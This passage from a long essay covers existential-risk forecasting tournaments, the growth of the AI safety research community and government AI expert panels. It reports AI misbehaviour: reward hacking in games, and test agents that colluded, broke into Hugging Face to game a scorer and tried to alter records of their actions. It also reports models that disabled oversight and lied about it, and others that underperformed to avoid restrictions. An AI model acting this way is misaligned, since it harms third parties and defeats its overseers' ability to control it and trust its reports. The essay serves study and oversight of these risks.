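| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |
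| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The asteroid estimates rule out the simple explanation that specialists exaggerate every danger. The two groups agreed where records of past events provide a base rate, but they differed about eightfold on AI, which has no such record.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about the technology than about its effects. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters expected regulation and slow adoption to limit the impact. These are partly judgments about governments and markets, where AI researchers have no obvious advantage.

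Even the lower estimates may be too high. When the institute showed members of the public the odds of other rare events, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number available. Karger's team did not try this on the experts or the superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their estimates would have fallen.

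### Four months of argument

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which makes the fall in the experts' median hard to interpret.

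Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. The question was fair, given Goldman's point about followers who repeat their teacher.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it, because someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by disaster would also make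 ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

### The mathematics olympiad and other early results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

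One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

A Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The rule also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that the chance is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. For the olympiad, the scores are:

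- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955

The experts did better, but both scores are close to the worst possible. If AI had failed to reach gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005, so the superforecasters would have done slightly better. A single surprise can't show which group is more reliable, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen.

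Three other AI questions, about benchmark tests for language models, came out the same way. The Brier scores here treat each result as a simple yes-or-no event:

| Result | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
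| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The experts won all four comparisons, though a forecast of 50% would have been more accurate than theirs each time. The four results are also closely related, since anyone who expected fast progress in language models would have done well on all of them.

The questions on green technology suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Specialists expected faster change than generalists did on both AI and green technology, but they were more accurate only on AI, where change was fast.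 Their better forecasts on AI may reflect greater knowledge of the technology or just greater optimism about it.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. In 2005, Tetlock had found much the same about political specialists. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

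### What the scores leave open

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same views as the least accurate quarter. Karger had expected this, because a question about next year's computing costs requires different knowledge from a question about how governments will respond to AI over eighty years.

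Brier scores cannot settle the matter directly either. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, a negligible difference. If it has, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. Researchers would need to observe many similar risks to tell the two estimates apart, but there is only one transition to advanced AI. With a hundred independent risks, the chance of seeing no disaster would be about 5% if the true rate were 3%, and about 68% if it were 0.38%.

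The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The organisers needed a clear way to settle the question and chose the word of one philosopher, which suggests that the subject had few accepted authorities.

### Looking for the roots of the disagreement

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had spread their attention over too many topics. Rosenberg therefore led a smaller project on AI alone, with 22 people. A worried group of specialists initially put the chance of disaster by 2100 at about 25%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.1%. The two groups hardly converged, even though they spent dozens of hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well.

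The researchers also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The best one they found was an independent evaluator such as METR concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. Sceptics gave it a chance of about 1%, but said that if it happened, their estimate of disaster would rise tenfold, to 1%.

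Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included the death of half of humanity as well as extinction. Much of the dispute seems to be about how quickly the danger will arrive. The rest may come from general beliefs about how fragile the world is, since participants in the 2022 tournament who worried about AI also tended to worry about pandemics and nuclear war.

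### A standing panel of experts

In 2025 the institute started a panel to answer questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members as computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and the public. The panel's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and their median forecast was 60%. Mowshowitz reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.16, better than a 50% forecast would have earned, though the proof came fourteen years before the deadline.

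The institute also misreported the answers to one of the panel's early questions. Members had predicted which description of AI progress the panel would later choose, but the institute presented their answers as probabilities of the progress itself. According to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected, the blogger titotal published an analysis, and the institute revised its report. Armstrong and Sotala's error had stood for four years, so this correction is a sign that more people now check such work.

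The superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the survey of April and May 2026, in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

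Members also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Events thus moved the superforecasters closer to the experts, which four months of argument in 2022 had hardly done. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. In early May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

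In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel returned to catastrophe, again defined as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2022 experts gave an unconditional estimate of 12%, but they were different people, so the lower figures do not show that experts have lowered their estimates. For smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts, reversing the usual order. They put the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 70%, while experts put it at 62%.

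### Whether policy should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates, which they call speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They examine three possible grounds for a probability. Insurers can count past car accidents, but no set of past events is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical theory, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and society will develop. The third ground is the judgment of forecasters, but their skill on ordinary questions does not show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

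The tournament's results support much of this. Forecasting skill did not predict views on long-term risk, and changing the wording changed the public's estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, give little attention to the risk of alien invasion. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

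In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger replies that decision-makers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A legislator who holds a hearing on AI and extinction, for example, assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. If people write their estimates down, others can at least see where they disagree.

Any decision about a risk implies something about its probability, even if the decision-maker refuses to give a number, as Posner's backwards calculation showed for spending. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of the loss is above 0.01%. A minister who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. A minister who adopts only policies that would be useful even if there were no risk is treating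 the risk as zero wherever protection is expensive.

In this example the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% both justify the rule, so the minister doesn't have to choose between them. If the rule cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the decision would depend on which group the minister believed. Karger recommends this kind of check. He cites a study by the economist Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, where the choice between the two groups made a large difference. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that both groups might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and that nobody knows how much risk the rule would remove.

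Their objection is strongest against costly restrictions, but it applies equally to a decision to speed AI up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the panel's median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The same panel thought rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 2% to 10%. With eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths, and the health gain would take about 56 years to prevent that many. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the health gain would offset it in less than six years.

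## AI safety as a research community, 2014 to 2026

Forecasts of the risks of advanced AI depend on research into how AI systems go wrong and what would prevent it. In 2014 only a few people did this research full time. By 2026 AI safety had training programmes, large donors, a growing share of the papers at major conferences, and many critics. Karnofsky could not find a field with expertise on these risks, but one may have formed since he looked.

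### From a book to a research agenda

Burden and colleagues treat Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as the end of a period of largely theoretical work on AI safety. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, but neither was an AI researcher. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) took a debate on Edge.org as broadly representative of the case against Bostrom. Stuart Russell thought many of the critics had missed the strongest arguments. These critics discussed conscious machines with hostile emotions, while Bostrom warned of a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

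Russell had co-written the leading AI textbook, so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, giving the subject a research center at a leading university. Many academics remained suspicious. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most of them considered the community "very fringe".

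In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. The sum was large for the time; GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

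The letter rested on a list of research topics that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out with help from people at the conference. The near-term topics include unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, and autonomous weapons. For computer scientists there are four more:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
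- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Russell and colleagues then apply the same thinking to AI that could outperform people at most mental work. They argue that few researchers could confidently call the chance of such AI negligible, though they don't claim it is likely. They recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They write that a modest chance would justify modest spending, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison leaves out a difficulty that Parson had raised about Posner's calculations. Research may produce nothing useful, whereas an insurance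 policy pays out if the house burns down.

The agenda put driverless cars and superhuman machines under the same headings, so researchers could support work on safety without taking a position on extinction. This probably helped the letter collect signatures, but it also made them hard to interpret. GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought that loss of control deserved research. It argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way, because the signatories were either experts who took the problem seriously or people well placed to examine the danger who had signed without looking closely at it.

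This argument is defensible, although drawing the same conclusion from opposite facts is usually a reason for suspicion. Researchers could also have read the document, rejected its long-term half and explained why, which would have counted against the risk. GiveWell had looked for such explanations, including by approaching senior computer scientists, and found few that it thought were any good.

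### Turning a worry into an experiment

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine-learning researchers problems to work on without first accepting Bostrom's argument. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists the five problems as harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising systems when human attention is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt were also scientific advisers to Karnofsky's organisation.

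Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is scored on how much dirt it picks up, when it should be scored on how clean the floor is. Suppose the room contains ten units of dirt, each worth one point, and picking up a unit or emptying the container takes one step. A robot that cleans the room and stops earns 10 points, but one that empties its container onto the floor whenever the room is clean, and then starts again, earns 910 points in 1,000 steps.

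The original worry was that a machine far more capable than its makers might seize control of whatever produces its reward and then prevent people from interfering. Nobody could test this in 2016, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper published that year by Amodei and co-authors, suggested studying a small version of it. Researchers would give a learning program in a simulated world a "delusion box" that lets it distort its own observations so that it appears to be doing well. They could then see whether ordinary programs learned to use the box, and which changes to their training prevented it.

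Later in 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark, then both at OpenAI, described a real example, a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average scored 20% more than human players.

Experiments like these gave researchers the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise. Researchers could see whether a proposed remedy stopped the boat from circling, and other laboratories could check the result. But the boat program lacked the abilities that had made reward hacking look like a possible cause of catastrophe. It could not hide what it was doing, reach anything outside the game or stop its programmers from switching it off. A researcher could become an expert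 on reward hacking in games without knowing whether any remedy would work on a system that could anticipate it.

### How large the community has become

In 2015, MIRI and the Oxford institute had a combined budget of about $2 million, enough to pay for about twenty people at $100,000 each, and some of the Oxford staff worked on other subjects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Transformer published that figure in 2025, so it covers at most two years and averages more than $100 million a year, about fifty times the two institutes' combined budget.

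The number of AI safety researchers depends heavily on how safety research is defined. Roytburg and Miller looked at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and, using a broad definition, found 1,233 people who had written at least two papers, all about safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) use a narrower definition, which covers research on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Only 27.3% of the safety papers they could match from Roytburg and Miller's collection met it. If the same proportion applied to people, about 340 of the 1,233 would qualify. Neither figure includes company researchers who don't publish.

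The growth is clear even on the narrow definition. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from about 35 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to about 1,300 (6.4%) in 2025. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, also grew about twentyfold in three years.

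By these measures, AI safety easily passes the third test for a field, which is whether enough people study a problem to correct one another, but only if those people study the same problem. Reviews of the literature suggest that many do not.

### What safety researchers study

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines what peer-reviewed work on AI safety had covered up to 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from eleven influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers. They read these and removed those that were not mainly about AI, did not aim at safety, or applied only to a very narrow use, which left 383.

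They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example when a classifier fails because part of its training data is mislabelled. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, and includes papers on systems that modify themselves, resist correction or threaten human existence. Many of the remaining papers concern attacks on classifiers, or robots that must learn without damaging anything.

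Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that it should welcome people who have no interest in extinction risk. This conclusion partly reflects how they searched for papers. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for that word was bound to return a lot of work on noise. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers do much of their writing about loss of control, and they acknowledge both omissions.

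Still, their review gives reason for caution about identifying experts by counting publications. A minister who wants advice on the danger of losing control of AI might consult a well-cited safety researcher who specialises in mislabelled photographs. The boundaries of the field are also in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simple view that any project which aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work.

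That simple view would include AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have long disagreed. Some ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to guide how a system is designed.

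Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers, then labelled each author by the mix of keywords in their papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors were in the same category. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

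The separation between the communities is probably real, but the 83.1% figure overstates it. Two people who write a paper together both take part of their label from that paper, so co-authors would often match even if nobody cared which community the others belonged to. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the link between authors and their own papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration reflects a few very prolific authors.

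Silva and Oduro found a sharper contrast in what the two communities write about. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers but only 11% of the safety papers. Of the safety papers, 94% depend on automated measurements, and none of the 2,182 names Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias.

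A safety researcher could answer that a paper about preventing extinction has no reason to name particular groups, because extinction would kill everyone. That is a fair reply for a paper on controlling a model, but a weaker one when safety researchers advise governments on which risks are acceptable, since people who would be affected differently may reasonably disagree. The figures are also relevant to the first test, whether a field's training covers the whole problem, because researchers who mostly run automated measurements on models get little practice in judging how companies, governments and the public will behave.

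### Insularity and money

Critics also object to how the community decides what to believe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, much as an anthropologist might study a laboratory. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student may read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the forums' advice, take a job at an AI company, and then help to shape how that company thinks about risk. People thus absorb moral convictions and factual claims together, and Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand the combination to assess the claims.

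The study is qualitative, so it can describe how such a community might go wrong but can't show how often it does. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), concludes from it that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish the materials behind their results and disclose their attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders can challenge their work.

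Transformer gives examples of the community's close ties. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, homes and friends with the people who fund them or who work at AI companies. Joining the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, requires the trust of existing members, and a job in the field is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering published methods.

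A group of researchers has compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. Some ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The group fears a similar mistake because most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that dangerous AI might arrive soon. The group wants stricter experiments because it takes the risk seriously.

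Safety researchers mostly answer that they cannot wait for formal publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, since overworked reviewers sometimes hand the task to a chatbot. A new result posted on the forums may get detailed criticism within days.

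Speed justifies publishing before peer review, but not avoiding it altogether. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. The first suggests that some of them were not looking for criticism from strangers.

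AI safety research depends on a few donors because effective altruists began paying for it when hardly anyone else would, and US government agencies still have little interest in funding it. But a researcher who needs Coefficient Giving's money has a reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible, so Goldman's warning about agreement still applies. Many of the other researchers work for AI companies, which have different interests.

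### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2016 Karnofsky gave a second reason for the lack of experts, which was that the risks did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem. This is now much less true. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about it for a week. After Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

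METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents that received them looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. People at first thought that the agents broke in to steal solutions, which is how The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the incident.

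OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so a simple misunderstanding of the instructions cannot explain what happened.

This was reward hacking, and it involved much that the early experiments had left out. The boat program could exploit only its own game, while these agents accessed another company's computers, worked together and tried to alter the records of their actions. Researchers who had studied reward hacking since 2016 had picked a real problem, and they already had a name for it and a body of experiments on it.

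The break-in is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR does not report that they had any lasting ambition beyond it. The break-in was also partly a failure of ordinary computer security, since better isolation would have stopped it, and security engineers clearly have expertise that AI companies need. But they can't explain why training produced agents that would do this once the isolation failed, or predict whether more capable agents would do worse.

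### Who could find out what happened

Different people could answer different questions about the break-in:

| Question | Who had the evidence by late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Had someone broken into Hugging Face? | Hugging Face |
| Were OpenAI's agents responsible? | OpenAI, from its internal monitoring |
| Why did they do it? | OpenAI, and the three outside investigators it had let in |
| What happened in earlier incidents during training? | OpenAI, since these lay outside the investigators' remit |
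| What exact instructions had the agents received? | OpenAI, which left them out of its report |

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. It did not pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

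These are better conditions than outsiders had before, and the transcripts changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Without them, even a professor with thirty years of experience could have contributed very little. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

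The same problem affects research on new models. Transformer puts the cost of training a leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, using more than 100,000 specialised chips. No university can afford this, so many of the people who know most about how the newest systems misbehave work for the companies that sell them.

Those companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would become than about its drawbacks. These accounts come from at most two unnamed people, but they describe what one would expect of a business.

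The bias may lead companies to understate or overstate the danger, depending on the claim. Transformer also argues that companies sometimes benefit from frightening the public, because a company that calls AI extremely dangerous can present itself as the responsible one that ought to build it first. An outsider therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that things are worse than the companies admit.

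In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

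Apollo has published the terms on which it can report. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

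Other fields also depend on evidence that companies produce. Drug makers run most of the trials of their own drugs, yet medicine has experts on drug safety. But a drug regulator can demand the trial data and refuse to approve the drug without them, while METR needed an invitation to investigate. METR admits that, when it wrote its report, it worried that its conduct might discourage companies from letting investigators in again. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

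## Government expert panels on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have stopped looking for an academic field to consult about AI and have set up their own panels, which required them to decide who counts as an expert. Two international panels have published enough about their members and methods to show what the governments decided.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older panel began with a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where political leaders asked for a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The panel published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

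Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, counts over 70 contributors to the interim report, including 32 nominated by countries and 26 senior advisers. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the European Union, nominated people to an advisory panel, but these nominees only comment on drafts. A separate team of 33 writers, not chosen by governments, decides which comments to accept, and Bengio takes final responsibility.

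The list of writers gives their employers but not their disciplines. Eighteen worked at universities or academic research institutes, twelve at think tanks and other independent research organisations, and one at a government research agency. Two were independent. None worked for a company that develops leading AI models, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

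Several of the twelve writers came from organisations close to the AI safety community, such as Apollo Research, so the criticism that this community is insular applies here too. But the writers also included Sayash Kapoor, a critic of catastrophe probabilities, and the 24 senior advisers included Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan, as well as Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. With all these people commenting on it, the text has had more hostile readers than most of the literature it summarises.

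### What it concludes on loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It requires systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. All three conditions must hold, like the inputs to the AND gate in Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

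The evidence on ability was mixed in February 2026. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that high scores would restrict their use. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto.

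On tendencies, the report explains how training can give an AI system a goal nobody intended. Researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location, which during training had looked exactly like learning to collect the coin.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They found too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would become more serious, and listed detailed threat models among the things still missing. Barrett and Baum had begun developing such a model nine years earlier.

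All the editions acknowledge disagreement among experts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that research on the risk was limited, and that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think its likelihood is modest but that it deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition adds that experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. It doesn't estimate a probability or count how many experts hold each view.

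The AAAI panel published its conclusion in 2009 without the reasons for it, whereas the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, gives the reasons but no overall conclusion. The report is more useful to readers who have time to weigh those reasons, but it leaves ministers to decide for themselves how much protection to pay for.

Parts of the report were also soon out of date. It said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by May METR's measurement of that length was 3.1 hours. It also said that models that try to evade oversight typically fail in basic ways or get caught, but in July OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

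### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They summarise existing research and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly also excluded military uses of AI from their remit.

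The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026. Besides expertise, the selectors considered gender, region, level of development and nominations from governments. The members elected two chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

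The table counts each member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI once, under the profession or academic discipline named in their short biography on the panel's *Panel Members* page. Members whose biographies describe only technical work on computing or AI count as computer scientists.

| Discipline | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and AI | 32 | Mostly professors and heads of research laboratories |
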